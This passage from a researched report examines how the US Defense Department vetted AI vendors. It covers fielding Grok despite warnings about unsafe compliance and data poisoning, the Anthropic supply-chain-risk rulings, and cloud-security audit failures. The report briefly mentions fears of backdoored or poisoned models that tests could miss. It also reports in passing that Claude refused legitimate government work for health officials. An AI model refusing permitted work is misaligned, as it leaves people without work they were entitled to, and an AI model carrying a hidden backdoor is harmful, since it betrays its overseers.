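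Warren and three other members of Congress then turned to DoD's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog. On 4 August they asked for a review of awards since January 2025, mainly those to companies with ties to the president's family. They cited the xAI award as an example because Emil Michael, DoD's technology chief, held between $500,000 and $1 million of xAI stock when DoD announced the award. Michael later sold the stock under a divestiture order from the government's ethics office and made about $24 million in profit, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The Guardian found that DoD announced two agreements with xAI while he owned the shares, according to Raw Story's summary.

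Michael's financial disclosure documents the stake. The letter says he was responsible for overseeing DoD's AI work when the department made the award, but it doesn't show that he chose xAI or dismissed a warning about Grok.

There is no public sign that the inspector general took up the request. The members complained that the office had declined four earlier requests on other subjects. The office's most closely related project, described in DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026), follows up on earlier recommendations about AI. The office announced it five weeks before the August letter, and the notice doesn't mention Grok. Even if the inspector general accepted the request, a review of conflicts of interest might not cover the test results. Public Citizen has filed records requests with GSA and the White House budget office about how the government approved Grok.

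### How DoD came to use Grok

SpaceX, which by then included xAI, was among the companies in DoD's 1 May agreements for its secret and more highly classified networks. The agreements covered future deployment, but Grok was in classified use within weeks. According to The Decoder, CDAO head Cameron Stanley stated under oath in June that Grok was one of four models supporting "mission-critical operations across Secret and Top-Secret classified networks".

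Stanley gave the statement in a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, brought against xAI over gas turbines powering a data centre in Mississippi. The NAACP says the turbines have no permits. The Justice Department wanted the court to dismiss the suit because the data centre served national security. A sworn statement from a named official is much stronger evidence that DoD uses Grok than anything in the Journal's report. But Stanley was helping to defend xAI's power supply, so he had a strong reason to stress Grok's importance and no reason to discuss its faults.

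Several headlines went further and tied Grok to American air strikes on Iran. According to the Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley said that Maven, DoD's targeting system, had enabled US forces to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. He also praised "the greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model". Neither remark shows how many of those targets involved Grok, and Maven had originally relied on Claude. Despite its title, eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* noted that the filing did not describe Grok as acting independently.

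Grok reached the unclassified portal GenAI.mil at IL5 on 31 August, though Hegseth's target had been the end of January. The product is called Starshield AI's Grok for Government, and DoD suggested using it for market research and supply chain management, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

DoD was using Grok on top-secret networks more than two months before it let ordinary staff use it for paperwork. One possible reason is that Maven already had its own approvals, so Grok could be added to it, just as Claude first reached a secret network through Palantir's system. GenAI.mil, by contrast, needed a hosted service with its own IL5 clearance. That clearance covers the security of the computers that run Grok, but GSA's complaint was about how the model behaves.

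*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters in September that people using Maven liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". This is the closest DoD has come to offering a later test result. However, Michael was relaying users' impressions of speed, and he had just led the campaign to replace Claude. Speed also doesn't show whether a summary of, for example, a missile report is accurate.

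### Overridden, or fixed out of sight?

The order of events supports the view that DoD overrode the warnings. Hegseth promised to put Grok on classified networks while GSA's report was still unfinished, or at least undated. He had just written in his AI strategy that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". The classified agreement became public about ten days after DoD's responsible-AI chief left. When asked about the findings, neither agency mentioned any fixes, although saying the problems had been fixed would have been the obvious reply.

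DoD could still have had good reasons to go ahead. The NSA's review was 15 months old by the time of the February agreement and covered an earlier model. GSA had tested Grok without the protections that DoD might add. An official who authorizes a system is supposed to weigh its remaining faults against its usefulness, and might reasonably accept an overly compliant model to play the enemy in a war game. The "Grok Gov Model" in Stanley's statement may also behave quite differently from the version GSA tested. The seven-month delay on GenAI.mil could have left time to fix faults, though ordinary paperwork would explain the delay just as well.

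What the public can see of a response to each concern is thin:

| Concern | Who raised it | Public sign of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Training data hard to trace | DoD's AI office under Biden | None |
| Too little red teaming | DoD's AI office under Biden | xAI agreed to government testing by CAISI in May 2026, without published results |
| Unsafe compliance without filters | GSA | A government version exists, but its safeguards are not public |
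| Proneness to data poisoning | Unnamed government reviewers | None |
| Security concerns other models didn't raise | NSA | None, and the review is classified |

Musk said in January that xAI would limit Grok's image tools to paying customers. That is the only change he or the company is known to have announced that winter, and it has little to do with a text model on a military network.

Both readings can be partly true. DoD seems to have decided to use Grok on classified networks first, since Hegseth announced the decision publicly before the last known review was finished and no finding changed it. But the reviewers' warnings might still have influenced how DoD ran Grok, including what it let Grok connect to, which filters it added and which tasks it kept from the model.

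DoD could clear up much of this, without releasing any classified findings, by giving the dates when it finished testing the Grok Gov Model and when the model first handled secret data.

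## On what grounds has an approved company been shut out?

DoD put Grok on classified networks despite its reviewers' warnings. By contrast, in March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth named Anthropic, which makes Claude, a "supply chain risk", even though the company had a Top Secret facility clearance and DoD had tested its models. This designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its systems on security grounds. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the move unprecedented. Until then, officials who wanted to keep a technology company out had usually pointed to its country of origin.

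### Exclusion by origin

Congress has ruled out some suppliers in advance. According to Lawfare, a 2018 law barred agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and from contracting with firms that used it.

In January 2025 the US Navy told its staff not to use the chatbot made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and other agencies soon blocked it. Congress then required DoD, in section 1532 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, to remove AI made by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The section also bars contractors from using that AI in DoD work.

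This kind of ban is crude but quick to apply, because officials don't have to test the model. It would exclude a copy of DeepSeek's model on a closed network, even though that copy would send nothing to China and might summarise reports quite well. Any backdoor planted in training would still be in the weights, and American officials have no way to inspect the company or clear its managers.

In August 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled on Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that DoD had put on its list of Chinese military companies. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the case, the judges held that DoD should have let Hesai respond before listing it, but they left the listing in place while DoD reconsidered.

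### Two laws, two definitions

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic at the same time. Both let officials exclude a supplier without the usual procedures for barring a contractor and require a finding of "supply chain risk", a term Congress defined differently in each law.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left DoD open to attack through its suppliers. The law defines the risk as the chance that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. DoD's 2012 instructions described the danger as subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An article in Just Security describes section 3252 as a tailored power to override normal contracting to protect the military's most sensitive systems.

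The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the head of any executive agency can use it. It refers to "any person" where section 3252 refers to "an adversary", and its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate". The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* sets out the required steps.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
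|---|---|---|
| Whose act creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared acts | Sabotage, malicious functions, or to "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology products that agencies buy |
| Advice required first | Consultation with procurement officials and, under DoD's rules, a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | Joint recommendation from the chief acquisition officer and chief information officer |
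| Company's right to respond first | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days to object, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Congress | Committees receive an explanation, including the less intrusive measures considered | Committees receive notice |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

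Challenges to a section 4713 decision go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to fight the two designations in different courts.

### From ultimatum to removal order

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and DoD discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. DoD wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

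Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February 2026. By Heck's account, which DoD did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and mentioned no security fault. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept DoD's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide it without the restrictions.

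Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave DoD and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing DoD to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have stopped an army boot manufacturer from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

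The formal process came after Hegseth's post. Emil Michael, DoD's technology chief, finished a four-page risk memorandum one business day later, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determinations the next day. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it received the notice on 4 March and the section 4713 determination on 19 March. It had sued ten days before the determination arrived.

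On 5 March DoD's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all DoD systems within 180 days. The ban also covered contractors' work for DoD.

Hegseth cited an "urgent national security interest" to justify acting at once under section 4713, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Yet he also required Anthropic to keep serving DoD for up to six months, a contradiction the company raised in its request for an emergency stay. It is odd to leave a suspected saboteur's software on secret networks until the autumn, though a phase-out can make sense because removing a tool from active operations overnight is also dangerous.

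### The four-page memo

DoD's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael instead wrote the assessment of whether Anthropic was a threat, while also leading the contract negotiations with the company. He later explained that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the job of assessing AI suppliers, but DoD had not changed the regulation.

His most alarming claim, and the central one in the memo, was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. DoD's file contained no technical support for it. On 17 March Michael still told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter the model or shut it off. In a second declaration a week later, about three weeks after the memo, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access "is not DoW's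 true concern".

Michael also warned of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. But an installed model doesn't change, and DoD tests each replacement before deciding whether to install it.

Michael's warning about hidden biases and backdoors was better founded, but he offered no sign of either in Claude. DoD audited its installed Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not tell the court that it had found any. Its file also included an outside firm's due diligence report dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence in the report of the risks Michael described.

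Michael's best point concerned a proposed contract term. He wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and later said this referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, the company's leaders said there that DoD would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's two limits. No commander would want to wait for a software supplier's approval during an attack. If Michael's account is accurate, DoD had a sound reason to reject the term, but it was not a hidden danger, because both sides could see it in advance.

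Much of the rest of the memo is about Anthropic's behaviour. Michael described a "potentially manageable" negotiation that became an unacceptable threat as Anthropic insisted on its terms, spoke to the press "in an increasingly hostile manner" and questioned how DoD had used Claude in an operation. None of these events involved a change in the model.

After dropping the claim about shutdowns, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of its model by training its own moral and policy judgments into it. At the summary-judgment hearing, which Parloff covered for Lawfare, the government's lawyers relied on distrust of the company and the possibility of undisclosed guardrails. This theory fits badly with DoD's ultimatum, which Anthropic could have satisfied by signing DoD's terms, because a company willing to poison a model could do so under any contract.

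### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim and called the government's measures "illegal and baseless".

She held that the definition in section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, so it does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. DoD's case depended on inferring sabotage from stubborn negotiation, and she found nothing to support that inference. If asking questions or refusing terms could make a supplier an adversary, the Defence Secretary could apply the label to almost anyone he found difficult.

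Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss alternatives. DoD had ordinary ways to end the relationship, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its speech and by giving it no chance to respond first. She reasoned that if DoD had asked, Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's misunderstanding of the technology. She saw the government's stated reasons as a pretext, citing among other things a 4 March email in which Michael, two days after his memo, told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

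The finding on speech is more debatable than the rest. Hegseth's threat on 24 February depended on whether Anthropic accepted the contract terms, and by Heck's account Hegseth did not complain about the company's public statements. Lin answered that DoD had worked within Anthropic's limits for two years while clearing and praising the company, and that nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the press reported the dispute. Michael's memo supports her reading, since it lists Anthropic's public statements among the reasons for distrust.

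The judge's order blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government admitted had no legal basis. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said DoD remained free to choose another AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

A month later, Anthropic lost the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

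The three judges had already shown how they might disagree. In April they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, saying they were reluctant to manage how DoD buys AI during a war. They also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery (D.C. Circuit order of 8 April). At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

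Katsas held that section 4713 does not require malice because people can "manipulate" a product without bad intent, the National Law Review explains. On his reading of the word, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

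This reasoning avoids the weakest part of Michael's memo. Anthropic cannot shut down an installed copy of Claude, but any refusals trained into the weights are installed with it. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Claude has refused legitimate government work before, though the known case involved health officials using the ordinary commercial version.

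The argument has two weaknesses. Testers can find ordinary refusals more easily than almost any other fault, because they only have to make the request. Anthropic also told the California court that, apart from the dispute over limits, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, and DoD did not contradict this. The two disputed limits were contract terms that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. The D.C. Circuit majority could still call DoD's fear reasonable, because courts review security predictions far less strictly than claims about past events.

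The majority also accepted that DoD had no less restrictive option. DoD had not given Anthropic the advance notice that section 4713 requires, but the majority treated this as harmless error, according to Mondaq (2026). Five weeks earlier, in the Hesai case, the same court had refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. One possible difference between the cases is that by June DoD had ruled on a request to reconsider Anthropic's exclusion and kept the exclusion in place.

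On speech, the majority found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused to accept a contract term (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Lin had concluded from much the same events that the company's public criticism was a substantial cause.

Henderson thought the majority had misread section 4713. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that it does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as grounds for exclusion. The online summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* attributes the opposite view to her, apparently because it omits a "not".

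The wording of section 4713 partly supports each side. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. But the list also includes "extract data", which need not be hostile, and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item. The majority's reading is reasonable but broad. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, so under this reading they manipulate their products too, and DoD would choose which of them to call a risk.

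The rulings are formally compatible. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion because she was applying a law about adversaries. DoD may therefore exclude Anthropic under section 4713 but not under section 3252.

### After the rulings

After the decision, Hegseth posted "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". The decision's legal effect was narrower than his post implied, and much narrower than his February order. Mondaq notes that contractors do not have to remove Claude until a DoD contracting officer tells them to in writing, and that the ban then applies to work on that contract. A contractor that uses Claude for unrelated commercial business does not necessarily violate the ban. The decision also does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

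On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to the request. Morse based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

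Even if Anthropic wins, DoD might not return as a customer. DoD had set a deadline of 30 September to stop using Anthropic's products. DefenseScoop reported in September that the department was poised to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. Maven's users could already use ChatGPT and Grok instead.

Other officials kept working with Anthropic. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed collaborating on the company's new Mythos model. News reports cited in Lin's order said the NSA had begun using it. The NSA is part of DoD, which had just ordered all its offices to remove Anthropic's products.

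### Can distrust alone disqualify a vendor?

DoD has a serious argument that trust matters even when a model passes its tests. Tests can miss a backdoor, and the agency never sees most of the training, so every buyer of a frontier model relies to some extent on its maker's honesty. Facility clearances already work this way, because investigators judge a company's owners and managers even if they have never leaked a secret.

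Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, adds that a company can't expect to be a critical military supplier while reserving control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for commanders (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026). An officer planning an operation has reason to prefer a supplier whose terms don't require judging whether the mission is allowed.

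The government also argued in court that DoD needed a way to reach beyond its own contracts. Claude first arrived on a secret network through Palantir, so declining to buy from Anthropic directly would not have removed it. Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors.

Anthropic argued in its D.C. brief that Hegseth "did not discover malicious code, hidden access, or covert ties to a foreign adversary", according to MLex. DoD's distrust came largely from things Anthropic had said openly. That openness is weak evidence of bad intent, because a company planning sabotage would have signed the contract and kept quiet.

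Punishing candour also makes vetting harder. Reviewers need vendors to volunteer information like that in Amodei's January email about Claude's failure modes, and another vendor watching this case could reasonably conclude that disclosing less is safer.

Trust is a legitimate criterion, but an agency ought to base it on facts that others can check. For example, officials might show that a vendor had lied to them, hidden a bad test result or changed a model without telling them, and the vendor could then respond. DoD showed nothing of the kind about Anthropic. It did have good reason to prefer a supplier with fewer conditions, and it could have acted on that by ending the contract and telling its contractors to use another model.

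DoD could also have tested the fear that persuaded the D.C. Circuit. It had Claude Gov on its own networks, so its testers could have given the model several hundred lawful military requests, including some close to the two disputed limits, and counted the refusals. The file DoD gave the California court contains no such count.

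## How well have agencies checked contractors' security claims before?

DoD has published little about how it checks AI vendors' claims. Auditors and journalists have documented much more about how it and other agencies check ordinary cloud providers and defence contractors, and AI vendors go through the same reviews. A model on Amazon's government cloud relies on the same FedRAMP file as other services there, and similarly overstretched officials sign its authorization to operate.

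### Audits of DoD's AI

Emil Michael said in June 2026 that 1.5 million DoD personnel were using GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Neither DoD's inspector general nor the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, appears to have published an audit of the portal or the contracts behind it.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's work on AI has mostly concerned matters other than contractors' security claims. In November 2024 it published an evaluation of how well the CDAO provides and governs AI, which found that the CDAO was overdue on some required work. Eight months later the CDAO made the four frontier AI awards.

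In February 2026 the inspector general finished a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, had adopted Maven, DoD's targeting system. The report is classified, and the DoD Office of Inspector General has published little more than its title, number and date. It is dated 10 February, about two weeks before xAI's agreement for classified use became public, so it almost certainly does not cover Grok.

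### What the approving officials had read

The best public evidence about cloud approvals is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023). It covered five Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps systems that ran on three commercial cloud services.

DoD's rules require an authorizing official to read what the FedRAMP and DISA reviews found and to keep reading the provider's monitoring reports after approval.

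All three cloud services had the right approvals at the right Impact Level. None of the five officials had reviewed all the required documents.

| System | Service | Official's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives Safety Knowledge Enterprise System | Army | Did not know of the requirement, and thought the earlier reviews had already dealt with the provider's risks |
| Navy Enterprise Resource Planning | Navy | Relied on internal scans and on the earlier approvals |
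| Tailored Multitenancy Integrated Service | Air Force | Claimed to have reviewed the risks at the first approval but had no evidence of it, and did not read the monitoring documents afterwards |
| Cloud One | Air Force | Relied on internal scans after approving the system |
| MarineNet | Marine Corps | Did not ask for the documents |

Internal scans examine the part of a system that the military runs, so they miss faults in the provider's machines underneath. The auditors examined the providers' records and found that the three services had significant unfixed vulnerabilities between them. The public version of their report leaves out the number. An attacker could have used such faults to bypass login checks, gain extra privileges or change a system's settings.

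The auditors examined only five systems and did not choose them at random, so their findings can't give a failure rate. They still suspected a wider problem, and the officials' reasons support that suspicion. All five officials believed that the FedRAMP and DoD processes were enough. They relied on the existence of an approval, although it was mainly useful to them for the list of risks that came with it.

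The Army and Navy agreed to re-evaluate their systems' authorizations, and DoD's chief information officer agreed to stress the importance of the rules. The Air Force promised to update its guidance but did not say whether it would re-evaluate its two systems, and the recommendation that it do so remains open. In July 2025 DoD issued another memorandum telling offices to review the documents, which suggests that the earlier reminder had not been enough.

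### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that engineers in China had been helping Microsoft maintain DoD's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held IL4 and IL5 data, which DoD allows only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle.

Microsoft employs people around the world. Indy Crowley, the manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that DoD had raised hiring Americans to maintain the cloud, but that Microsoft thought this would cost too much. The company instead used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who carried out its foreign engineers' instructions.

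An engineer in China would file a request to work on a fault, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two met on a video call. The engineer then sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the federal cloud.

Escorts were the safeguard, but many could not tell what the commands did. One staffing contractor advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour and required a secret-level clearance, but listed technical skills only as "highly preferred". An anonymous escort at that firm said its team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges with China-based staff each month.

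Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said that if someone ran a malicious script named "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea". He also thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited number of systems. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, cited audit logs and other controls, and called the remaining risk minimal. ProPublica did not find that any of the engineers had attacked the government.

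DoD had received at least one warning. In 2024 a former contractor, Tom Schiller, complained to a DoD hotline and to members of Congress. The inspector general's office at DISA interviewed him under oath and spoke to three other people connected with the contractor. It closed the case that August and passed the information to DISA's management. Yet when ProPublica asked about the escorts a year later, DISA's spokesperson at first could not find anyone who had heard of them. John Sherman, DoD's chief information officer under President Biden, said he "probably should have known about this".

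Microsoft replied that it had described the escorts in the documents it gave the government. A month later ProPublica obtained one of those documents, a 125-page system security plan dated 28 February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, several paragraphs headed "Escorted Access" explain that a screened operator accompanies "non-screened personnel" who need to work on the government cloud. The plan does not mention China or foreign engineers, or state that the escorts might work for a staffing company.

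The plan disclosed the escorts but did not make the most important fact clear. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. Sherman called the episode a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

Microsoft hired and paid the outside assessor, Kratos, as the federal process requires. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not say whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could include foreigners. It rejected an anonymous former Microsoft employee's claim that Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted.

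Microsoft defended the sessions as "tightly monitored" and said its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems. DISA also said the escorted experts only guided the administrators who did the work. The administrators did type the commands, but that gives little reassurance if they didn't understand them.

Microsoft then stopped using China-based engineers for DoD's cloud. Defence Secretary Hegseth wrote in a post quoted by ProPublica that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access DoD systems. In August DoD sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, ProPublica reported.

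The rules DoD issued in September were narrower than Hegseth's post. They ban cloud vendors from using personnel based in China and require a record of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica. DoD had already said it might in some cases accept escorted foreign engineers who could view systems but not work on them.

### Approval after the fact

ProPublica's second investigation, published in March 2026, examined how FedRAMP handled Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. It drew on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

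The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor had evaluated it. FedRAMP received the package that April. Its reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show how information travels between servers and where the system encrypts it, because an intruder can read any data that travels unencrypted.

Microsoft said diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Some months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where data is encrypted and decrypted. Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. John Bergin, Microsoft's representative in the talks, countered that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing".

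A former reviewer said that the two assessment firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, also had doubts, and that in 2020 they privately told FedRAMP they could not get enough information from Microsoft to do a proper assessment. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos stands by its official recommendation of the product and denies that it would approve anything it could not fully vet. If the reviewer's account is right, the firms gave the government a different opinion in private than in the formal report.

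FedRAMP abandoned its review of Microsoft's GCC High in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft that the company would have to start again. Microsoft asked the Justice Department for help. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft against FedRAMP. Rogers had approved GCC High in 2020, so a rejection would have left her department responsible for a product that government reviewers had turned down. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and said her hiring had no connection to the review.

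A new FedRAMP director restarted the work in 2024 with a different team. The team got through only two of the many services in GCC High, email and Teams, and found fundamental problems, including in how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. Its summary reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. In its summary, the team noted that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product. FedRAMP's rules had let agencies adopt it during the long review, and defence contractors, including Boeing, had also bought it. FedRAMP attached conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks.

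DoD also went ahead with Grok despite reviewers' doubts, but it did not yet depend on Grok when it decided to. With GCC High, each year of delay made a refusal harder.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible, and has met the conditions of the authorization. It also says FedRAMP never shared the reviewers' harshest findings with the company. Bergin called those findings "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him.

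The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. That works only if agencies assess the risks, and the five DoD officials in the 2023 audit had relied on FedRAMP and DISA to assess the provider's. FedRAMP has also shrunk to about two dozen employees, with a budget of $10 million a year.

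### Contractors who scored themselves

Defence contractors also keep sensitive unclassified files on their own computers. A DoD contract clause requires them to protect these files by meeting 110 security requirements. Companies generally assess themselves and enter their scores in a DoD database.

In 2019 the inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. It recommended that DoD enforce basic measures such as strong passwords, and that contracting officers confirm compliance instead of assuming it. As of October 2023, some of the inspector general's recommendations on contractor security had been open for more than 1,500 days, according to Mondaq.

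A company with a false score mainly risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

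The government alleged that, between January 2018 and October 2024, ILC billed for work knowing it had not met the security requirements in its contracts. For much of that time, it allegedly had no adequate system security plan. It also allegedly submitted inaccurate assessments of its own security and stored engineering documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the required standard. The settlement resolved these allegations without a trial, and the government did not identify any breach.

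Such cases are rare for an industry of about 200,000 companies. Pacific CMMC Intelligence's *The November 2026 Deadline Is Real* (2026), a contractors' newsletter with an interest in alarming its readers, puts cybersecurity settlements under the Act at $52 million for the previous fiscal year. That total would equal four settlements the size of ILC's.

In December 2025 the Justice Department also announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, ProPublica reported. She allegedly misled agencies about the security of a cloud platform, hid its faults from outside assessors, and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government. If the allegations are true, the case shows that even an honest assessor can approve an insecure system, because the vendor controls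 what the assessor sees.

### The certification programme

DoD created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 so that it would no longer have to rely on contractors' own claims about their security. Contractors would have to reach a set security level to win a contract, and outside assessors would check those doing more sensitive work, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). After companies complained about cost and complexity, DoD simplified the scheme and issued the final rule in October 2024.

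| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Who was to assess | Who assesses during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic contract information | 15 | The company, every year | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the company | The company, every three years |
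| 3 | The most critical controlled unclassified information | 134 | DoD's own assessors, every three years | Not in force |

DoD started its CMMC programme with self-assessments in November 2025 and planned to require outside assessors from 10 November 2026. GAO warned in March 2026 that DoD had not worked out what to do if there were too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were only around 100 in May and that experts thought the programme needed thousands. The only available count of progress is from Infonaligy, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* reported that 1.4% of companies had the certificate they needed.

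After auditing how DoD authorizes the firms that assess contractors' security, the department's inspector general recommended verifying assessors' credentials and regularly confirming that the firms still qualified, according to Mondaq. DoD accepted some of the recommendations in principle.

DoD suspended the requirement for outside assessments on 13 July 2026. Government research had suggested that the requirement would drive many businesses out of the defence industry, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reported that on 3 September DoD told contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from solicitations and existing contracts.

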